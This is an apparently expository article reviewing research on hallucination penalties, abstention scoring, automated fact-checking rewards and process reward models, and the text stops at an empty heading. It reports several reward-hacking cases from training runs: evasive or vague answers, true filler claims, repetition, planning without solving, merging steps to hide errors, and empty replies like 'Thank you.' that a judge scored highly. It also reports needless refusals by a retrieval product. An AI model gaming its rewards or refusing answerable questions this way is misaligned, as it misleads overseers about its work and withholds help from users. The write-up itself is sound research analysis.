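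OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the research, compares the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much the scoring rule can matter. The last column applies a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

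The older o4-mini wins on accuracy. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order.

The 2026 paper includes a test that helps show whether the newer model, GPT-5-mini, was withholding answers it knew. In the paper's own run, the model got 16.0 percent of the questions right and 20.8 percent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty and asked for its best guess, it answered nearly every question, getting 21.8 percent right and 76.7 percent wrong. Assuming it was equally accurate in both runs on the questions it answered both times, fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct. The model was therefore mostly justified in not answering, although it did withhold some correct answers.

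Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target in the question itself. The instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring: one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know," and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is the net-scoring threshold solved for the penalty. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper lists 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

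A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, answering gives the higher expected score only above 75 percent confidence. In GRPO training, this scoring and the error penalty produce identical advantages, because one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other.

### Frontier models and silence

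To test stated penalties, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tried, including zero. At zero penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

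At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A model that answered only the questions it was nearly sure of would have done better still, scoring above zero, and these models clearly knew many of the answers.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but other researchers found almost no such response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models about penalties from 0 to 100 on questions in mathematics, science and other expert subjects. The models answered almost every question even when the penalties made frequent abstention optimal. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made a negligible difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same for 11 frontier models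 on mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties up to 100.

The different questions may explain the disagreement, since it is probably easier to notice that one doesn't know a date than to notice an error in a long calculation. The wording seems a less likely cause. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, but a small check with penalties gave similar results.

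A policy could still respond to a penalty during training. A model that reads about a penalty in its prompt has to work out what to do, but a policy in training can learn to abstain after doing so a few times by chance and scoring better. Training experiments are needed to measure how far policies shift toward abstaining when "I don't know" has its own reward.

### When the model can't tell its good claims from its bad ones

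The formulas so far assume that the model has an accurate probability for each claim. Suppose instead that it has only one estimate for all five claims about the councillor, the 71.6 percent rate at which such claims are right. With k = 4, each claim then loses 0.42 points on average, so silence scores best, and the penalty removes a claim that was 98 percent likely to be right along with the weak ones. A model with more accurate probabilities for each claim would have kept the first two and earned 1.4 points.

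The confidence a model states in words is often a poor guide to its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, Wang and colleagues recorded an average stated confidence of 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.50. They then applied the k/(1 + k) rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. All ten models scored higher than when they decided for themselves whether to answer. Yet at penalties of 10 and above, every model's average was still below zero, the score for complete silence, because the rule, though correct, relied on stated confidence that was too high.

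Better estimates of the chance of success can make answering worthwhile again. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a rule under which a model abandons a solution partway through when its estimated chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining. Their proofs assume this estimate is exact, but in their experiments a small added network produces it from the model's internal activations. On olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16 percent right when it answered everything. When the rule made it abstain on 90 percent of the problems, it got 64 percent of the rest right, compared with 34 percent for competing methods.

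With a penalty of 1 per error, those figures give net scores of about +2.8 points per 100 problems for the new estimates and −3.2 for the competing ones, so only the new estimates score better than answering nothing, which earns 0. But the number of problems solved also fell, from 16 per 100 to about 6, so the model that answers everything is more useful to someone who can check solutions easily.

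### When the judge rejects correct claims

Judges make mistakes as well, and rejecting correct claims has a direct effect on the threshold. Say the judge rejects a share a of correct claims and catches every wrong one. A claim with confidence p now passes with probability p(1 − a), so it pays only if

p > k / ((1 + k)(1 − a)).

The next table gives this threshold and, in brackets, how many of the five claims the model should make. If a claim is exactly at the threshold, both numbers are equally good.

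| Correct claims the judge rejects | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (4) | 0.80 (2 or 3) | 0.90 (1 or 2) |
| 5% | 0.53 (4) | 0.84 (2) | 0.95 (1) |
| 10% | 0.56 (4) | 0.89 (2) | 1.00 (0) |
| 20% | 0.63 (3) | 1.00 (0) | above 1 (0) |

With a penalty of 4 and a judge that rejects one correct claim in five, even a claim that is certain to be correct earns nothing on average. With a penalty of k, silence scores best once the judge rejects more than 1/(1 + k) of correct claims, even if every claim the model could make is correct. A stricter penalty therefore requires a more accurate judge. At k = 9, a judge that rejects just one correct claim in ten already reduces the average score for a correct claim to zero.

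Accepting a share b of wrong claims has the opposite effect. A claim then passes with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, which makes weak claims more attractive. Kalai and colleagues point out that model judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Real error rates can be large enough to change which answer scores best. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the judge for both training and evaluation. They cite an accuracy of 82.3 percent for it against human labels, which doesn't show how the errors split between wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted claims. If the judge rejected 17.7 percent of correct claims and accepted 17.7 percent of incorrect ones, a penalty of 4 would require a confidence of 0.96 instead of 0.8, and any penalty above about 4.6 would make silence optimal however confident the model was.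 With a penalty of 1, the one used in their training runs, the threshold would stay at 0.5 because the two kinds of mistake would cancel out.

A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. If it rejects whatever it can't confirm, correct claims about obscure matters will fail more often than correct claims about famous ones. The policy would then leave out the facts a user is least likely to find elsewhere, even if the judge's average error rate looks acceptable.

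### When a penalty does not favor silence

One inequality covers these cases for a single question. If silence scores s, answering pays when

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b > (k + s) / (1 + k).

Correct answers must earn something, because otherwise no finite penalty gives a right-hand side that a model can meet. The judge must accept correct answers at a rate above the right-hand side. The policy also needs some answers that exceed this threshold and a way to identify them. For answers with many claims, the score must also sum over the claims or include coverage, because an average or an all-or-nothing score favors giving only the safest claim, even when the other conditions hold.

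Developers can lower the confidence threshold for answering by penalizing silence too. With a perfect judge and a penalty of 4 for errors, a one-point penalty for not answering moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than silence. No single setting suits every question because, as Kalai and colleagues note, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds that training with a fixed penalty fits a model to only one threshold, so if the harm from errors changes, developers generally have to retrain the model or switch to another.

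When a system is usually right, even a fairly heavy penalty favors answering. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that look up documents before answering. They used a penalty of 4 and did not tell the products about it. All three were right on 97 to 98 percent of the questions they attempted. CustomGPT.ai, made by the researchers' own company, declined 11.1 percent of the questions and had the lowest net score, 0.767. OpenAI's product declined 3.3 percent and scored 0.862.

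CustomGPT.ai scored zero on each question it declined. At its usual accuracy of 97.5 percent, it would have averaged 0.875 points per question by answering. The declined questions may have been harder, but answering them would have broken even at 80 percent accuracy. In a third of its failures in pilot runs, the product refused to answer even though it had retrieved a passage containing the answer.

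## Rewards that check an answer's facts

The scoring rules above assume a judge that can count the correct and incorrect claims in an answer. Automated fact checkers attempt this. Training experiments often rely on FActScore (2023), which its designers built for biographies, or VeriScore (2024), which also handles other topics. Both work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each stating a single piece of information.
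2. The program looks for evidence on each claim. FActScore uses Wikipedia, and VeriScore uses Google.
3. A language model labels each claim as supported by the evidence or not.
4. The program computes factual precision, the share of supported claims.

VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims that it can't confirm. For example, the sentence "In December 1993 shuttle astronauts installed small corrective mirrors and a new camera" would yield one claim about the mirrors and one about the camera. If the search found evidence only for the mirrors, the sentence would have a precision of 0.5, although both claims are true.

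VeriScore often rejects claims it should accept. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. It accepted about 35 percent of the claims in biographies by Llama-3.1-8B. If the same error rates hold for those biographies, it rejected roughly 40 percent of the claims it should have accepted.

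Precision also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. It fell by about 20 points when Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The claim splitting also varies, with two runs on the same answers producing identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Programs that check an answer's facts were long too slow to use in training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports that, when checking claims one at a time, FActScore took 198 seconds and about 52 searches per answer, and VeriScore took 235 seconds and about 33 searches. At that rate, VeriScore would have needed more than five months to score the 61,000 answers in the *MatrixReward* run. Running the steps in parallel cuts the time to about 11 seconds per answer.

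### Sentences that escape the check

VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. This makes sense for evaluation, since nobody can look up whether a museum is worth visiting, but it means opinions, advice and questions don't affect an answer's score.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes this exemption in its judge's instructions. The judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of a source. The last label covers opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. An answer passes the factual check if every sentence is supported or exempt, so a policy could pass with "I'm not certain, but it's a fascinating subject. Which part would you like to discuss?"

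Judges that check facts reward vagueness over an honest estimate of confidence. From "There may have been some issue with the optics," a judge might extract the claim that the telescope had an optical problem, which is easy to confirm, or it might skip the sentence as too vague to check. Neither outcome hurts the score. A specific hedge such as "probably 1993" is riskier, because a judge that drops the "probably" will treat the year as if it were stated with certainty.

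Researchers differ on how to score an answer that makes no claims. Wang and colleagues count it as correct in their evaluation, while Amatya and colleagues give it a precision of zero. The choice made a large difference for FAITH, one of the training methods Amatya and colleagues tested, which had reduced most answers to a few words. On a set of general factual questions, FAITH's precision was 0.10 with the answers that made no claims included and 0.78 without them.

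### What models learned from accuracy rewards

A model can maximize precision by giving only its safest claim, but training has also produced other shortcuts. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to explain its answers to yes-or-no questions. Their first choice of fact checker was too slow, so they asked a larger model whether each explanation was factually correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward.

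The small model began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote that the snow leopard is a cat, then repeated the sentence. Ramnath and colleagues added a reward for varied wording, and the model began to give incomplete explanations. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped. The researchers give examples rather than counts, so it isn't clear how common either behavior was. These explanations don't help answer the questions, but they contain no obvious falsehood for a judge to catch.

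*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a larger model, with 14 billion weights, that researchers at the Chinese company Baidu trained with FActScore as the reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while coverage (counted up to 32 supported claims) fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On two other tests, coverage hardly changed, but a model judge preferred the new answers to the old ones only about 30 percent of the time, for reasons the claim count didn't capture.

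Coverage fell much more in another of the Baidu runs, which started from a model without any post-training. A small model estimated how likely each claim in an answer was to be true, and the factual reward was the average of these estimates. LongWiki precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and coverage fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, describe a similar outcome as "an evasive strategy," in which a model avoids errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with a reward that gave one point if every claim in a long answer was supported and zero otherwise. The reward also subtracted up to 0.2 points for answers with little detail. Adding detail could therefore raise the expected reward only if it lowered the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 20 percentage points.

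They report the average number of claims per answer and the share that were correct. Multiplying the two gives the average number of correct claims per answer, and the remaining claims were wrong.

| Model and test | Correct claims, before → after | Wrong claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
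| Qwen3-4B, LongFact (broad factual questions) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

On biographies, where most claims had been wrong, training mainly removed errors, and Qwen3-4B stated more correct facts than before. On LongFact, where about nine claims in ten had been right, Qwen3-4B lost about three correct claims for each error it avoided. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, since the counts don't measure relevance. Still, the results fit the worry that penalizing errors also suppresses knowledge, and they suggest that the loss is greatest where the model was already reliable.

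The share of answers without any error exaggerates the improvement on biographies, because refusals counted as error-free. For Qwen3-4B, this share rose from 5 to 44 percent, but the model had also learned to refuse about 30 percent of these questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two replacements for the penalty on thin answers. In the first, a judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model and gave a point if the new answer was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This did little to raise the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the untrained model's answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the short, accurate ones, despite its instructions.

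The second replacement divided the number of claims in an answer by the number in the untrained model's answer and rewarded a higher ratio. Answers grew longer again late in training, but this version was the least accurate of those compared on all three tests. The reward counts a false claim the same as a true one, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

A claim-count reward doesn't always reduce precision that much. When the Baidu researchers added one to FActScore, coverage on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.65, while precision fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. On LongWiki, precision fell more, from 0.65 to 0.57, as coverage rose from 0.47 to 0.62.

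### Meta's three-part reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to build a reward without these side effects. They report that rewarding only factual accuracy made answers much shorter and less detailed, since an answer can get perfect precision by stating a single safe fact.

Models could also exploit a reward for the number of correct facts by listing facts that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes, who is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation. In the extreme case, a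 model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

Chen and colleagues therefore combine three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

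Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model as it was before training, writes the reference answer and then judges whether the new answer is better. With μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds about as much to the reward as ten points of precision.

The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also changes which answers score best. One claim that is certain to be true earns 1/2, while fifty such claims earn 50/51. In the councillor example, where a single claim scores best under plain precision, the expected scores for one to five claims become 0.49, 0.63, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.60, so the best answer has three claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that this term rewards additional claims at a given precision, even without the detail term.

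The added 1 may explain why the published results differ from the researchers' account of shrinking answers. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
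| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| First term and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the first term alone, answers contained fewer claims in total but more correct ones, so by this measure they were no less informative. GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers more often, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts that had little to do with the question.

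Adding the detail term gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. On inspection, the researchers found that general, true statements of limited relevance had inflated both precision and detail. But at λ = 0.01, doubling the number of correct claims adds less than 0.01 to the reward, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

Adding the quality term raised the win rate above 50 percent and lowered precision by less than two points. Adding a small detail term then produced about four more correct claims and lowered the win rate slightly. At λ = 0.1, the model stated 88 percent more correct facts than before training, but the win rate fell to 45.7 percent. The researchers chose the version with λ = 0 as their main model, so the reward used for their headline results has only two of its three parts.

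In one of their examples, a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out the doubtful names and figures and supplied the street address, but it gave the address twice and added filler, such as that the hospital "provides a range of services." VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even when an answer repeats them.

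### Preference pairs of equal length

Before this training, Chen and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes less compute. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. No judge has to score new answers during training, so slow fact checking matters less.

The more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter one, because it lacks the other's false statements. A model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer short answers. To prevent this, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and kept the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the preferred answer's length was within 10 percent of the rejected one's. They dropped questions with no qualifying pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

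The resulting model reached 67.8 percent precision with 25.7 correct claims per answer, slightly more than the original model's 23.5. Matching lengths may have kept the answers from shrinking, but they still became less helpful, with a win rate of only 37.8 percent. The researchers don't report a run with unmatched pairs, so how much matching helped is unknown.

An earlier stage of the same project had no such protection. To teach the model the format, the researchers trained it on the most precise of ten answers it had written. Precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision may have caused this drop, but this stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering, which could have changed its answers in other ways.

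### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including Meta's. They ran the Meta method for 400 training steps, about 11 percent of the original number. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, whereas Meta updated the whole model.

| Test | Measure | Original study | Reproduction |
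|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Biographies | Correct claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| General factual questions | Precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| General factual questions | Correct claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Precision rose by only 1.1 and 2.8 points, and the number of correct claims fell instead of rising. The reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Training had hardly started to optimize it, so the result doesn't refute the original study. Amatya and colleagues say this too, and they had predicted a small gain. The two teams' measurements also differ. On the general questions, the same untrained model made 20.0 correct claims per answer in one study and 30.7 in the other.

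The short reinforcement learning run can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their results already differed after the format-teaching stage, which comes first. Chen and colleagues report that this stage alone raised biography precision by more than ten points. Amatya and colleagues, using the examples Meta had released for that stage, measured a change from 35.1 to 35.3 percent. Differences in training or in the fact checker could be responsible.

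The reproduction also measured what Amatya and colleagues call filler claims, which are true but don't address the question. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, and 36 percent of the trained model's biographies contained at least one. That share ranged from 36 to 46 percent among the models that wrote full-length answers, so this model was at the low end, and the result doesn't show that the reward taught it to add filler. Training was so short that a reward favoring filler may not have had time to produce more of it.

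Removing irrelevant claims before scoring lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general questions. These figures are upper limits because, in the human check, the relevance filter correctly judged 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

Precision can be misleading when answers are very short. In a comparison of all five methods, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies but averaged only 0.4 correct claims per answer, compared with 12 for the original model. The reward was probably not the main cause of this drop, because supervised training on short answers had already cut the average biography from 274 words to three.

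FactAlign, another of the five methods, includes coverage in its target. It treats an answer as good if its F1@K, with K set to 100, is above the model's own average. The model that FactAlign's developers released made 19 percent fewer unsupported claims and 6 percent more supported ones than the original model. Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce this improvement by retraining, but they used a smaller model and left out part of the original training data.

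### One point for a flawless answer

Another proposal from 2025, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, has a judge compare the whole answer with retrieved documents and award one point if it finds no error and zero if it finds any. The judge doesn't have to split the answer into claims and count them, but this all-or-nothing scoring penalizes long answers heavily.

Binary and fractional rewards have performed similarly. Wang and colleagues, who used a binary reward, also tried rewarding the share of supported claims. This gave slightly higher claim accuracy, but they kept the binary reward. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the binary retrieval-augmented reward with a VeriScore reward on four models. The table shows the average F1@K, in percent, over five sets of questions. The last column gives the results of the paper's own method.

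| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards produced final F1@K scores within a point of each other on every model. On the two smallest Qwen models, neither reward raised the score noticeably above the untrained model's. Equal F1@K scores could still come from different balances of precision and coverage. The closest evidence that reports the two separately is Wang and colleagues' LongFact result. With their all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-4B's precision rose from 90 to 97 percent while its correct claims fell from 20.3 to 14.3.

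### Dropping only the least certain claims

Calibration-aware generation, the method in the last column, tries to teach a model which of its claims to leave out. The model first reasons about the question. Luo and colleagues then check each reasoning step with VeriScore and label it reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. The model trains on the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer so that it learns to produce the labels itself and act on them.

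In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, precision rose from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. Changing unreliable labels to reliable ones made the trained model's answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Both the rewritten answers and the labels improved results on biographies, where Qwen3-14B scored 43.5 before training, 48.1 after training on rewritten answers without labels, and 54.7 after training on both.

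The trained Qwen models may have lost correct claims even though their F1@K rose. Their answers became 56 to 63 percent shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3 to 13 percent. Removing 15 wrong claims and no correct ones from a 100-claim answer would raise its precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. The answers shrank by far more than 15 percent, so they must have lost correct claims too, unless they fit far more claims into each sentence. F1@K may not show this loss because it doesn't count correct claims beyond K. GPT-5 wrote the answers used for training and also checked facts in the evaluation, which may have favored this method.

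Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user choose the balance by prompting for a biography with a given level of confidence, such as 90 percent. To make training examples, the researchers had a small model, Mistral-7B, write a biography and then asked it whether each fact was true. They ranked the facts by the probability it gave to "True" and removed the least certain ones until the rest met the target, as measured by FActScore.

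This procedure removes few correct facts if the model's confidence is a good guide to which facts are correct. If the model gives a false claim high confidence, the procedure removes every fact with lower confidence first, including the correct ones. The researchers left out examples where no set of remaining facts met the target.

| Share of facts that should be correct | Original model | Original model with the instruction | Trained model with the instruction |
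|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| At least 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The percentages are the share of biographies that met the target. Asking for more confidence did not help, and training helped most at the strictest setting. The trained model met the 100 percent target more often than either of the easier ones, perhaps because it wrote so little in those biographies that it had less to get wrong. Even so, more than three quarters of the biographies at that setting missed the target.

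Gong and colleagues plot precision against the number of facts and find that the trained model generally gives more facts at the same precision, though they describe the gap as modest. At equal precision, a higher total means more correct facts, but because the count includes incorrect facts, the total alone can't show how many correct ones the model left out as the target rose.

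## Judges that look for mistakes in reasoning

A fact checker can look up each claim separately, but whether a step in a mathematical solution is right depends on the steps before it, and one bad step can ruin everything that follows. Two kinds of automated judge handle such work: process reward models, which score every step, and critics, which write out the faults they find. Both can reward a policy for leaving out the difficult part. Whether a process reward model does so depends largely on how the training run combines the step scores into a single reward.

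### Turning step scores into one reward

Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of a solution scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, each an estimate of the chance that the step is correct. The policy could also have stopped after the first step, or padded the solution with four trivial steps scoring 0.99 each. The table compares these answers under four rules, with the best in each column in bold.

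| Answer | Sum | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.90 | **0.90** | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| All four steps | 3.30 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| All four steps plus padding | **7.26** | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.91** |

The ordinary four-step solution doesn't come first in any column. The sum grows with every step that scores above zero, so it favors padding. The product, which works like the all-or-nothing rule for claims, shrinks with every step that is less than certain. Harmless padding doesn't change the minimum, but adding steps can never raise it. In the average, easy steps dilute a doubtful one.

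The choice between summing step scores and taking their minimum matters less when a process reward model only picks the best of several finished solutions, because the policy hasn't trained against the rule. Researchers using the models this way typically take the minimum. Reinforcement learning, however, normally adds up rewards over time, so the sum is the default in training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models and proposes an alternative called PURE.

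### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues trained their judge on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for single steps in mathematical solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the judge scored 57.5, one point above the previous best process reward model. They then used the judge to train Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight answers per problem.

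Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. Adding known correct answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

One of the paper's examples helps explain what went wrong. The policy wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of calculation, four of them wrong. Under the sum, the credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The last column shows the credit under the rule that the researchers propose instead. (Their own example uses a softened version of that rule, and both columns leave out the comparison with other answers.)

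| Step | Judge's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, correct | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, correct | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

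The sum gives the planning steps large positive credit and discourages every calculation step, including the two correct ones. The three planning steps alone would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. The policy learned to plan without solving. Given the expression 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, whose value is 12, it wrote seven steps with headings such as "Explore Angle Relationships Using Multiple-Angle Identities." The seventh step was to add up the results, but the answer contained no results or final number.

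### The minimum and its failures

Under PURE's rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The researchers implement this by multiplying each score r_i by a weight,

w_i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then adding up the results as usual. When the constant T is small (they use 0.1), almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

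Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It reached the same accuracy as training on known answers in about 30 percent as many steps. But two more kinds of reward hacking appeared.

One incentive to write fewer steps came from the way the researchers first compared answers to the same problem. They subtracted the other answers' average score per step from the score of each step in an answer. Suppose the other answers each have eight steps and a total score of 0.8, or 0.1 per step. An eight-step answer with the same total ends up at 0.8 − 8 × 0.1 = 0, while a one-step answer with that total ends up at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

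The training code treated a blank line as the start of a new step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put entire solutions into one step. In the paper's example, the policy is asked for the length of a triangle's median, places the corners wrongly, and answers √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. With only one score for the whole solution, the judge could no longer locate the mistake. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the average per token, using the maximum permitted answer length.

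In the other, simpler hack, the policy began to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the judge gave these replies high scores. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. In the run the researchers plot, it began at training step 270, when the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

The judge couldn't detect this because, like most language models, it has a causal attention mask, which prevents it from using later words when it processes earlier ones. It scores a step from the problem and the text so far, which don't indicate whether anything will follow. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and would be harmless at the start of a longer reply.

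Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring step can also reward stopping early. Cutting an answer short doesn't change the scores of the remaining steps, and removing steps can't lower the minimum, so the shortened answer always scores at least as well as the full one. In the nine-step example, the minimum is 0.75 for the three planning steps alone and −0.70 for the complete attempt. PURE stopped giving extra credit to the opening steps of a failed solution, but the policy could still raise its score by stopping early. It probably took longer to learn this because it rarely stopped early by chance.

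### Adding some known answers

Cheng and colleagues then gave the policy an extra point for a correct final answer on 800 randomly chosen problems. The process reward model was the only judge for the other 7,200. With the minimum rule, training was about as stable as training on known answers alone. An empty reply can't earn the extra point, and a problem's wording doesn't indicate whether it is one of the 800.

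The best model from this run averaged 53.3 percent on the five benchmarks. The researchers report 49.3 for the process reward model alone, although the five scores they list average 48.3. Most of the gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average of the other four rose by less than a point. For two other starting models, the known answers added two and three points. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't include the damage from training past the collapse, and preventing that collapse may be the more important benefit.

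Known answers didn't prevent collapse in every run. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started writing long, repetitive solutions, and within five updates these had taken over. They still ended in the right answer, so they earned the extra point.

### When extra steps pay

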